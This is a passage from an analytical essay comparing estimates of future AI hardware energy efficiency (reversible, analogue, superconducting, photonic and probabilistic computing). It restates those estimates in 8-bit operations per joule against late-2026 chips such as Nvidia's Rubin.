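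The alternative is to buy more chips and run them slower. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire, explained to FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts the power to a quarter, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip for half the electricity. At 2023 prices, a second H100 cost $30,000 and would have saved about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Much of that price was Nvidia's profit, but even at a manufacturing cost of $3,000, the extra chip would cost twice what it saved. Buying extra chips makes sense where electricity is scarcer than chips, as it may be for a data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection.

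Measured gains are still small. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire's early tests suggested it could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified this at the time. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, later used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a 1.41-fold gain for an adder, which is equivalent to that saving, and a 1.77-fold gain for a plain array of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a 2-fold gain. The chip ran at 500 megahertz, a little over a quarter of the H100's clock rate.

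Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that its second chip would aim for competitive performance. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. DeBenedictis has written papers with Frank, who now works at Vaire, so his view is not entirely independent. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expected mainstream adoption to take a long time because adiabatic computing is slow.

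Two problems account for much of the gap between 1.4-fold and 400-fold. Frank and Edwards left out the extra circuits that reversible logic needs to keep its intermediate results. They also assumed that a resonator can return nearly all the charge. Sandia simulated one that would lose only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, but used a simple model in place of real logic. According to the IRDS chapter, such low loss is hard to achieve in practice because the logic must draw almost the same charge whatever data it processes, or it distorts the wave that drives it.

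### Multiplying inside the memory

Analogue compute-in-memory multiplies inputs by an AI model's weights inside the memory that stores them, whereas a digital chip moves the weights from memory to separate multipliers. Each memory cell is an adjustable resistor whose conductance (how easily it passes current) represents one weight. A voltage applied to a row of cells represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, which gives the input times the weight, and the currents from a whole column add up on a shared wire. A 256-by-256 array does 65,536 multiplications and additions in one step.

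The IRDS chapter puts the ultimate limit for such arrays at a few attojoules for one multiplication and addition, compared with 0.5 to 1 picojoule in digital AI hardware. That is a gain of about 100,000-fold or more.

Converters remove most of this gain. The rest of the machine is digital, so a circuit has to turn each input into a voltage and each column's current back into a number. If reading one column to 8 bits takes 1 picojoule, which is plausible for a good converter, then across 256 rows it adds 4 femtojoules to each multiplication and addition, about a thousand times the array's own limit. The gain over digital hardware falls to between 125-fold and 250-fold, before counting the input converters, the control circuits and the traffic between arrays.

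An 8-bit reading is also a compromise between precision and energy. The sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can require 16 bits to write exactly, so an 8-bit reading loses the lower eight. Where electrical noise sets the limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples the converter's energy. Designers can split a weight across several cells, but that requires more readings.

The sceptical Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* points out that temperature, interference and differences between cells all shift an analogue signal slightly. It says most analogue computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic.

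Training is harder than running a finished model because each update has to change a cell's conductance by the right amount, with no check afterwards. Real cells respond differently to increases and decreases, which tends to pull the weights towards zero. The most efficient way to update an array also handles one training example at a time, but developers usually train on many at once. For now, any credit should go mainly to inference with fixed weights. Some of that saving is possible without analogue circuits, since Samsung and UPMEM sell memory chips with small digital processors beside the memory banks.

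### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Superconducting logic switches with Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors, and its wires carry signals with almost no loss. The IRDS chapter cites an estimate of 10^-20 joules per gate at 5 gigahertz for an adiabatic version. A CMOS gate uses at least 10^-16 joules by Ho and colleagues' figures, so the gain at the device is at least 10,000-fold.

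The gate works at about 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, and a refrigerator has to pump its heat up to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least work this takes for each joule of heat:

(300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2 = 70 joules

Real refrigerators need more. The large helium plants that cool particle accelerators use roughly 250 joules, and small laboratory coolers use several thousand.

| Refrigerator | Work per joule of heat (joules) | Energy per gate, with cooling (joules) | Gain over a CMOS gate |
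|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 10^-20 | 10,000-fold |
| Perfect | 70 | 7 × 10^-19 | 140-fold |
| Large helium plant | 250 | 2.5 × 10^-18 | 40-fold |
| Small laboratory cooler | 5,000 | 5 × 10^-17 | 2-fold |

The energy lost in the power supply that drives the gates would reduce these gains further.

The same correction applies to newer devices. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics permits, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Amir warned that refrigeration shrinks this advantage considerably. If the million-fold figure excludes cooling, the advantage would fall to 4,000-fold with a large helium plant or 200-fold with a small cooler. These figures cover only flipping a bit.

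Scale is a bigger obstacle than cooling. According to a presentation in the Superconductivity News Forum (2023), a future control circuit would need half a billion Josephson junctions, when only about one million were feasible. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A superconducting AI processor would therefore have to keep its model in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, where reading each number takes as much energy as it does now. Memory uses about 136 of the H100's 700 watts, so even if everything else used no energy, the processor would be only about 5 times as efficient as the H100.

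Splitting Infinity also argues that superconducting computers inherit all the problems of analogue ones, which is wrong for digital superconducting computers. Magnetic flux in a superconducting loop comes in whole units, which helps to restore a weakened signal to a clean 0 or 1. The post's objections to the size of the components and the low temperatures they need are much stronger.

### Computing with light and with noise

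A photonic processor encodes its inputs in beams of light. The beams pass through a grid of optical components, each of which dims or redirects the light by an amount that represents a weight. A detector at each output adds up the light it receives. Beams of different colours can share the same path.

The IRDS chapter projects that photonic hardware will use 2 to 10 femtojoules for one multiplication and addition, compared with 0.5 to 1 picojoule for digital hardware, a 50-fold to 500-fold gain. The two figures probably cover different parts of the system. A whole H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, including its memory and control circuits, while the photonic figure covers only the unit that multiplies matrices. Nvidia's 4-bit research chip, which also leaves out main memory, used about 50 femtojoules per operation on a small language model. Compared with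 that chip, the photonic gain is 5-fold to 25-fold.

Even the photonic figure is a projection. Present designs tune their components with tiny heaters that draw power constantly, and small manufacturing differences throw the components out of tune. The IRDS chapter describes these problems as solvable in the short term. Splitting Infinity is less optimistic because optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, though it still ranks light as the most promising alternative. Size may matter less than Splitting Infinity suggests, since light crosses the grid in about 3 picoseconds and each component can do far more work per second than a transistor circuit.

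The post also notes that optical computing start-ups have recently turned to making optical links between ordinary chips. Links between chips use only 1% to 10% of an H100's power, so even perfect ones would hardly change a single chip's efficiency. They would matter more in large clusters.

Probabilistic hardware uses noise that other chips suppress. Its basic unit, the p-bit, flips at random between 0 and 1, and an input signal sets how often it is 1. Linked p-bits settle into likely answers to a problem without a digital chip calculating random numbers. Researchers have factored integers with a circuit of eight p-bits built from commercial magnetic memory technology. But a language model makes only about one random choice per token, after billions of multiplications, so large savings would require AI models that do much more of their work by random sampling.

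Normal Computing, a start-up, has built a related chip called CN101. ARIA, a British government research agency, presents it as a world first in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) and justifies the work by saying that AI uses orders of magnitude more energy than natural intelligence. That is a reason to look for better hardware, but it doesn't show that CN101 is better. ARIA also includes the chip in its own research area, so it is not an independent judge. An independent measurement of the whole system's energy use on a standard AI task would be much more informative.

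### Why the gains do not multiply

Some gains can be multiplied together. Frank and Edwards found that efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between two American supercomputers, ASCI Red of 1997 and Frontier of 2022. They split this into a 200-fold gain from better devices and a 208-fold gain from better architecture. These factors can be multiplied because both describe the same machine and the same energy total.

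Gains from a menu of technologies can't simply be multiplied together, because each applies to only part of the machine. Suppose three technologies, 10, 100 and 1,000 times as efficient as what they replace, are applied to the H100. One improves the arithmetic (about 148 watts), one the memory (136 watts) and one everything else (416 watts). The product of the three gains is a million. In the best case, the 1,000-fold gain goes to everything else and the 100-fold gain to arithmetic, and the chip becomes 45 times as efficient. In the worst case, everything else gets the 10-fold gain, and the chip becomes 16 times as efficient. Both results are far below a million because the part that improves least uses most of the remaining energy.

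Many of the technologies also compete for the same saving. An analogue array and a photonic grid both multiply matrices, so a chip that uses one for a calculation doesn't need the other. Other technologies overlap partly. Compute-in-memory shortens the path between weights and arithmetic, which leaves less energy for better wires to save. Some figures for one technology already include gains from another. The record efficiencies for one kind of analogue multiplication come from circuits that recover charge, and the figure of 10^-20 joules for a superconducting gate assumes adiabatic operation.

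Baselines differ too. Nikonov and Young compared their devices with a 2011 roadmap's forecast of a 2018 transistor. Vaire used a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the H100's, so its 1.41-fold gain doesn't show that Ice River beats a modern chip. Conventional chips also keep improving. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that a new IBM chip was up to 70% more energy-efficient than the company's 2021 design, and that IBM expects it could reach the market within five years. If leading AI chips keep gaining 40% a year, they will take about seven years to match a technology that is 10 times better than today's hardware.

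### Whether anyone could foresee a successor

Optimists reply that forecasters have rarely predicted a change of technology. A 1946 estimate that credited only vacuum tubes would have missed nearly all of the quadrillion-fold gain since ENIAC. Roadmaps have also underestimated CMOS itself, and the IRDS team has had to postpone its predicted end of ordinary scaling. A reader of Splitting Infinity objected that much of its case amounts to saying that someone would already have done anything that was possible, which would rule out any breakthrough.

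Vacuum tubes are the strongest example in this reply, but the transistor was smaller, cooler and more reliable than the tube, and eventually faster and cheaper. By contrast, each technology described above gives up something important to save energy, such as speed, precision, density or operation at room temperature. The recent surprises in chip-making support the optimists less, because FinFETs, nanosheets and stacked transistors are all forms of CMOS. They are reasons to doubt a low ceiling for CMOS, but little evidence about its rivals. Splitting Infinity calls a successor to CMOS "a trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up" despite many attempts. That is evidence against an easy successor, but weaker evidence against one that needs manufacturing methods nobody has yet.

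Neither extreme rule is mistaken on its own terms, but both leave out how likely a successor is.

Forecasters who agreed on the probabilities could still publish different estimates, depending on how they averaged the outcomes. Suppose they gave a 10% chance to a technology that reaches Forethought's ceiling and a 90% chance to CMOS stopping at 120-fold. Averaging the orders of magnitude gives headroom of about 350-fold, while averaging the multiples gives 300,000-fold, almost all of it from the unlikely case.

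## Putting the main estimates on one scale

Most of the published headroom figures can be expressed as 8-bit floating-point operations per joule, at the rated speed of a leading AI chip on sale in late 2026. The power figure covers the whole chip and its memory, and the speed figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.

FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, is the most convenient one for comparing the estimates. Developers both train and run models in it, and chip makers publish speeds for it. Forethought already counts 8-bit operations, and Ho and colleagues' 4-bit ceiling needs only one conversion. The scale has to specify floating-point operations because chips can be much slower on 8-bit integers. Nvidia rates Rubin, its newest AI chip, at 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second, 70 times its rate of 250 trillion for 8-bit integers.

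### What the newest chips achieve

Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU in some of its performance projections:

17.5 × 10^15 ÷ 1,800 = 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J

Rubin's true power draw may be higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gave 2,300 watts, from an unofficial source. It also reported that Nvidia would raise memory bandwidth from 13 to about 22 terabytes a second. The datasheet now lists 22, so the power figure may well be right too. At 2,300 watts, Rubin's efficiency would fall to 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

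AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 with 20,100 trillion FP8 operations per second, but has not disclosed how much power it uses. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, while Tom's Hardware had earlier mentioned a projection of 1,700 watts.

Google does not publish the power of its chips either. According to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), 9,216 of Google's previous-generation Ironwood chips do 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 10 megawatts. These are 8-bit operations (Data Center Dynamics, *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*, 2025). Gupta and Mugazambi claim in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) that Ironwood's two successors, the TPU 8t and TPU 8i, deliver up to twice its performance per watt.

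That would be 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/J, but probably not with 8-bit numbers alone. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) attributes the doubling to training that mixes number formats, including 4-bit ones. Sources also disagree on the number format behind the TPU 8i's headline speed. Gupta and Mugazambi list 10.1 × 10^15 operations per second with 4-bit numbers, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives almost exactly the same speed per chip for 8-bit numbers.

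| Hardware | Boundary | 8-bit operations per second | Watts | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | Chip | 2 × 10^15 | 700 | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, datasheet assumption | Chip | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1,800 | 9.7 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, reported rating | Chip | 1.75 × 10^16 | 2,300 | 7.6 × 10^12 |
| MI455X | Chip | 2.01 × 10^16 | 1,700 to over 2,000 (estimates) | About 10^13 |
| AMD's Helios, 72 MI455X chips | Rack | 1.4 × 10^18 | 245,000 | 5.7 × 10^12 |
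| Ironwood (2025) | 9,216 chips | 4.25 × 10^19 | 10 million | 4.3 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia's design with 40,000 Rubins | Data centre | 7 × 10^20 | 100 million | 7.0 × 10^12 |

The Helios row combines AMD's speed figure with ServeTheHome's power figure, which is a minimum. The last row, from Nvidia, looks optimistic because it allows 2,500 watts per GPU, including that GPU's share of the processors, switches and cooling. A Rubin GPU drawing 2,300 watts would leave only 200 for the rest. At a site with that power budget, either the chips run below their power limit or the site cannot reach its rated speed.

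A round 10^13 FLOP/J is a reasonable baseline for late 2026. Forethought's use of this figure in March 2025 was too high at the time, but hardware has since reached it. If Rubin does draw 2,300 watts, every headroom figure below should be about 1.3 times larger.

Rubin comes four years after the H100 and, running at 1,800 watts, is 3.4 times as energy-efficient with 8-bit numbers, a gain of 36% a year. At 2,300 watts the gain is 28% a year. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports a similar pace for Google's data centres, which deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, a gain of 43% a year.

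Energy efficiency with 16-bit numbers has improved little. Rubin does 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J, only 1.6 times the H100's figure and slightly more than the 2.1 × 10^12 that Epoch AI listed for Meta's MTIA in 2024. Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year, which uses 16-bit numbers, would have given a 3.8-fold gain over the H100.

The two results differ because designers have built the newest chips around short numbers. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, while the MI455X is 4 times as fast and Rubin 4.4 times. This specialisation therefore supplied a factor of about 2.2 in Rubin's 3.4-fold gain. Designers can't repeat much of that at 8 bits, because the newest chips already reach the fourfold speedup that the square rule predicts when the number of bits halves.

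### The estimates in 8-bit operations per joule

Each restated figure below is a ceiling or projection divided by the 10^13 baseline. Under the square rule, converting a 4-bit ceiling to 8 bits divides it by four.

| Original claim | Metric | Precision | Boundary | Paradigms credited | Ceiling, projection or target, in 8-bit FLOP/J | Restated headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDS, as reported by Frank and Lewis: 2-fold, 2022–2037 | Energy per switch | Not applicable | Logic gate | CMOS, fixed circuit | Projection: 1.7 × 10^13 in 2037 | 1.7-fold |
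| National Academies: 100 TOPS/W | Operations per joule | 4 bits, many zeros | No main memory | CMOS | Projection: 10^14 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^13 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues' model with the IRDS's wires and voltage: 11-fold | FLOP/J | 16 bits | Arithmetic circuit | CMOS | Projection: 6 × 10^13 | 6-fold |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 100-fold in 15 years | Energy and cost | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly CMOS | Projection: 2.8 × 10^12 × 100 = 2.8 × 10^14 in 2038 | 28-fold |
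| IRDS: light at 2–10 femtojoules per multiplication and addition | Energy per pair of operations | Taken as 8 bits | Matrix unit | Photonics | Projection: 2 × 10^14 to 10^15 | 20–100-fold |
| Ho and colleagues: 207-fold | FLOP/J | 16 bits | Arithmetic circuit | CMOS | Ceiling: 4.7 × 10^15 ÷ 4 = 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |
| Forethought: about 6 orders of magnitude | FLOP/J | 8 bits | Bit erasures only | Anything down to the Landauer limit | Ceiling: 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000-fold |
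| Shankar: up to 10^8 | Multiple of a thermodynamic limit | Not stated | Not stated | Microelectronic systems | Ceiling: 1 ÷ (4.14 × 10^-21) = 2.4 × 10^20, if an operation took one kT | 24,000,000-fold |
| Mechanical logic made of single molecules | Energy per logic step | 8 bits | Logic only | Reversible computing | Ceiling: 8 × 10^22 | 8,000,000,000-fold |
| AMD: 20-fold, 2024–2030 | Arithmetic, memory and links per watt | Mixed | Rack | Not specified | Target | Not convertible |
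| Kaarsberg and Shankar, EES2: 1,000-fold in 20 years | Energy per bit, instruction and application | Any | Whole compute stack, with software | Any | Target | Not convertible |
| *AI+HW 2035*: 1,000-fold in ten years | Useful work per joule | Any | Hardware, system and model | Any | Target | Not convertible |

Some conversions are rougher than others. The IRDS row covers only the 11 years left until 2037. The row for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is based on the assumption that the 2023 hardware they had in mind was the H100. The two numbers for light are based on counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as Nvidia does in its ratings.

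Shankar's figure needs the most caution because the slides do not specify which operation they compare with the limit. On the new baseline, one 8-bit operation uses about 24 million kT. A machine that erases the eight bits such an operation must lose could reduce that energy by a factor of at most 4.4 million.

Updating the baseline to Rubin shrinks the claimed advantages of optical hardware most visibly. Rubin uses about 0.2 picojoules per multiply-add, so the 50-fold to 500-fold advantage implied by the IRDS chapter falls to between 20-fold and 100-fold. The website Live in the Future lists one optical processor at 50 TOPS/W and the H100 at 2.9 to 5.7, a gap of 9-fold to 17-fold. Against Rubin the gap is 5-fold, though the ratings may not cover the same parts of the two systems.

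### Why some targets do not convert

AMD's goal can be converted to FLOP/J only as a rough bound. The company describes the result as 20 times more "floating point operations per second (FLOPs) per watt", but its measure also counts memory and link bandwidth. If the 5-fold gain that AMD still needs went entirely into 8-bit arithmetic, the Helios rack's 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J would rise to about 2.9 × 10^13, roughly three times the chip baseline.

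EES2 is harder to place because only one of its three measures, energy per instruction, resembles FLOP/J, and the software savings it includes would leave FLOP/J unchanged. *AI+HW 2035* has the same problem.

A SLAC research centre led by Shankar aims to build prototypes with 100 times the energy efficiency within five years, using existing software. Keeping the software fixed removes one source of confusion, but SLAC names neither a baseline machine nor a unit. If the unit is FLOP/J, efficiency would have to rise by about 150% a year.

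### Why Forethought and Epoch AI differ by a factor of 25,000

In 8-bit operations per joule, Forethought's ceiling is 3 × 10^19 and that of Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI is 1.2 × 10^15. The gap is about 30,000-fold when measured from Forethought's figure before Forethought rounds down the number of erasures per joule, and three changes to the inputs account for all of it.

| Change | Factor | Ceiling (8-bit FLOP/J) | Headroom left |
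|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's ceiling, unrounded | | 3.5 × 10^19 | 3,500,000-fold |
| A reliable switch uses 42 kT, not the Landauer limit | 60 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 58,000-fold |
| An operation takes 1,200 switches, not 10 erasures | 120 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 480-fold |
| The switches have to charge wires | 4 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |

Nearly all of the 60-fold change in energy per switch is reliability margin, and a circuit must lose that energy as heat unless it recovers its charge.

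The 120-fold change has two causes. Conventional chips erase the output of all 320 or so gates in an 8-bit multiplier, which accounts for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of 3.75, from 320 gates to 1,200 switches, covers the several transistors in each gate and some control circuitry. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) puts a 32-bit multiplication and addition at about 1,000 gates, which scales down to an intermediate count of about 60 erasures at 8 bits. The paper's figure probably leaves out the adders, because it is close to the 32 × 32 gates that produce the small products in long multiplication.

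The wires contribute a factor of 4. A factor of 2 comes from the energy they use at the midpoints, and another 2 from the uncertainty in the simulation.

A factor of about 1,900 (60 × 32) separates machines that lose both charge and information from machines that lose almost neither. This accounts for 3.3 of the 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the two groups agree about the physics behind it. Only the remaining factor of about 15 comes from the details of how engineers build ordinary chips.

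### How far each choice moves one estimate

The 120-fold figure for CMOS is a useful test case because all four choices can be applied to it. Each row changes one choice and keeps the other three at their yardstick values.

| Choice | Change | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8-bit operations on one Rubin | 120-fold |
| Metric | Count tokens, and credit one more gain outside arithmetic like Rubin's | About 700-fold |
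| Precision | 16-bit ceiling and 16-bit baseline | 130-fold |
| Precision | 4-bit ceiling and 4-bit baseline | 240-fold |
| Precision | 4-bit ceiling and 16-bit baseline (a mistake) | 2,100-fold |
| System boundary | Start from Nvidia's whole data centre | 170-fold |
| System boundary | Make everything on the chip except arithmetic only 10 times better | About 14-fold |
| Beyond-CMOS credit | Count everything down to the Landauer limit | 3,000,000-fold |

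The metric row uses Nvidia's claim that Rubin racks produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell racks. Rated 4-bit speed per watt rose only 1.7-fold between the two chips, so a factor of about 6 came from other improvements, such as faster memory, links and software. Such comparisons can use different settings for each chip, as in Nvidia's projection for eight-GPU servers, where only Rubin skips zeros in its calculations.

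Precision now matters less than it did. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers multiplied the headroom by four with the H100 as the baseline, but by less than two with Rubin. Precision can still reverse a conclusion. The MI455X has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, and ServeTheHome praises it for having more bandwidth per operation. That is true for 16-bit numbers, where the chip's speed doubled, but for 8-bit numbers its speed quadrupled, so bandwidth per operation fell by more than a quarter.

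Among estimates that stay within CMOS, the choice of system boundary has the largest effect, and it is becoming more important. If reading a bit from memory still takes 5 picojoules, Rubin's memory uses 880 watts at full speed, almost half of the chip's 1,800 watts. On the H100, memory's share was 19%. Newer memory probably needs less energy per bit, but even at 3 picojoules it would use 29% of Rubin's power. In that case, a chip with perfect arithmetic and unimproved memory would be only 3.4 times as efficient as Rubin.

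Chip makers are also widening the boundary. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) noted that Nvidia presented Rubin's speed at the conference for a 100-megawatt data centre rather than for one GPU. Nvidia also expects that smoothing out peaks in power use, with other improvements, will let operators install up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply. That would raise computing per megawatt of capacity without reducing the energy any operation uses.

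### What the experts still disagree about

Four real disagreements remain once the estimates use the same units, precision and baseline. Three concern CMOS, and they matter because the same model gives 6-fold headroom with the IRDS's values for wires and voltage but 120-fold with the ranges Ho and colleagues chose.

Control overhead is the number of transistors that must switch for each useful operation, beyond those in the multiplier. AMD's specifications for the MI455X give some new evidence about it. The chip has 320 billion transistors and runs at up to 2.4 gigahertz, so it has about 38,000 transistors for each 8-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, compared with about 74,000 for the H100. But the overhead has not fallen for 16-bit operations, where the MI455X has 154,000 transistors per operation and the H100 has 148,000.

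If a tenth of the MI455X's transistors switch on each clock tick, an 8-bit operation takes about 3,800 switches, three times the midpoint of 1,200. This suggests that the midpoint is achievable, especially for chips that do only one kind of arithmetic. Reaching it would provide a threefold gain, so the remaining 37-fold of the 120-fold headroom would have to come from reducing the energy used by each switch and its wiring.

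Lowering voltage is the clearest way to get some of that headroom. Taking a wire from today's 0.7 volts to the model's midpoint of about 0.25 volts cuts its energy 8-fold. Some engineers think a useful chip needs at least 0.5 volts, which would limit the cut to 2-fold. With the other inputs at their midpoints, the model gives 230-fold headroom at 0.25 volts and about 90-fold at 0.5. Chips running at 0.3 volts in ordinary data centres, even slowly, would largely settle whether useful chips can run below 0.5 volts.

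Wire length depends on how closely manufacturers can pack transistors. The model's most pessimistic value, 190 nanometres of wire per switch, is based on the IRDS, but the wider spacing in imec's 2026 roadmap would give 210. Physics allows much smaller transistors, so the roadmaps may be right about the next decade and more optimistic estimates right about the eventual limit. Using 190 nanometres and 0.5 volts, with everything else at its midpoint, reduces the headroom to about 26-fold.

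Chips sold since 2023 have already ruled out the worst case. With every input at its most pessimistic value, the model gives 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits, and Rubin exceeds that even at 2,300 watts. At least one of those values must therefore be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

The fourth disagreement, whether beyond-CMOS devices will work at scale, is much larger. Markov argued in 2014 that reversible logic would save little on conventional chips because wires and the amplifiers along them used 30% to 60% of the energy. Even gates that used no energy would make a chip only 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient. To get past this limit, adiabatic designs also recover the charge on the wires, but they need a very good resonator and a slow clock.

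*Bridging the Band Gap* describes an optical neural network, designed by Hamerly and colleagues, whose theoretical energy per operation is below the Landauer limit for an equivalent digital circuit. This violates no physical law because the central operation is reversible. Only measurements on complete machines can show whether they keep much of this advantage once lasers, detectors, converters and memory are included.

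### Questions to ask of a new headroom claim

- Does it count operations, tokens or finished tasks?
- How many bits does each number have, in the baseline and in the future figure, and does either of them skip zeros?
- Which chip is the baseline, and who supplied its power figure? For two of the three leading chip makers in late 2026, the answer is an outside estimate.
- Do both halves of the fraction include memory, wires and cooling?
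- Is the figure a ceiling, a projection or a target, and for what year?
- If it stays within CMOS, what voltage does it assume, how many switches per operation, and how much wire per switch?
- If it credits another technology, has anyone measured a complete system doing a standard AI task, and how does the result compare with the chips on sale that year?
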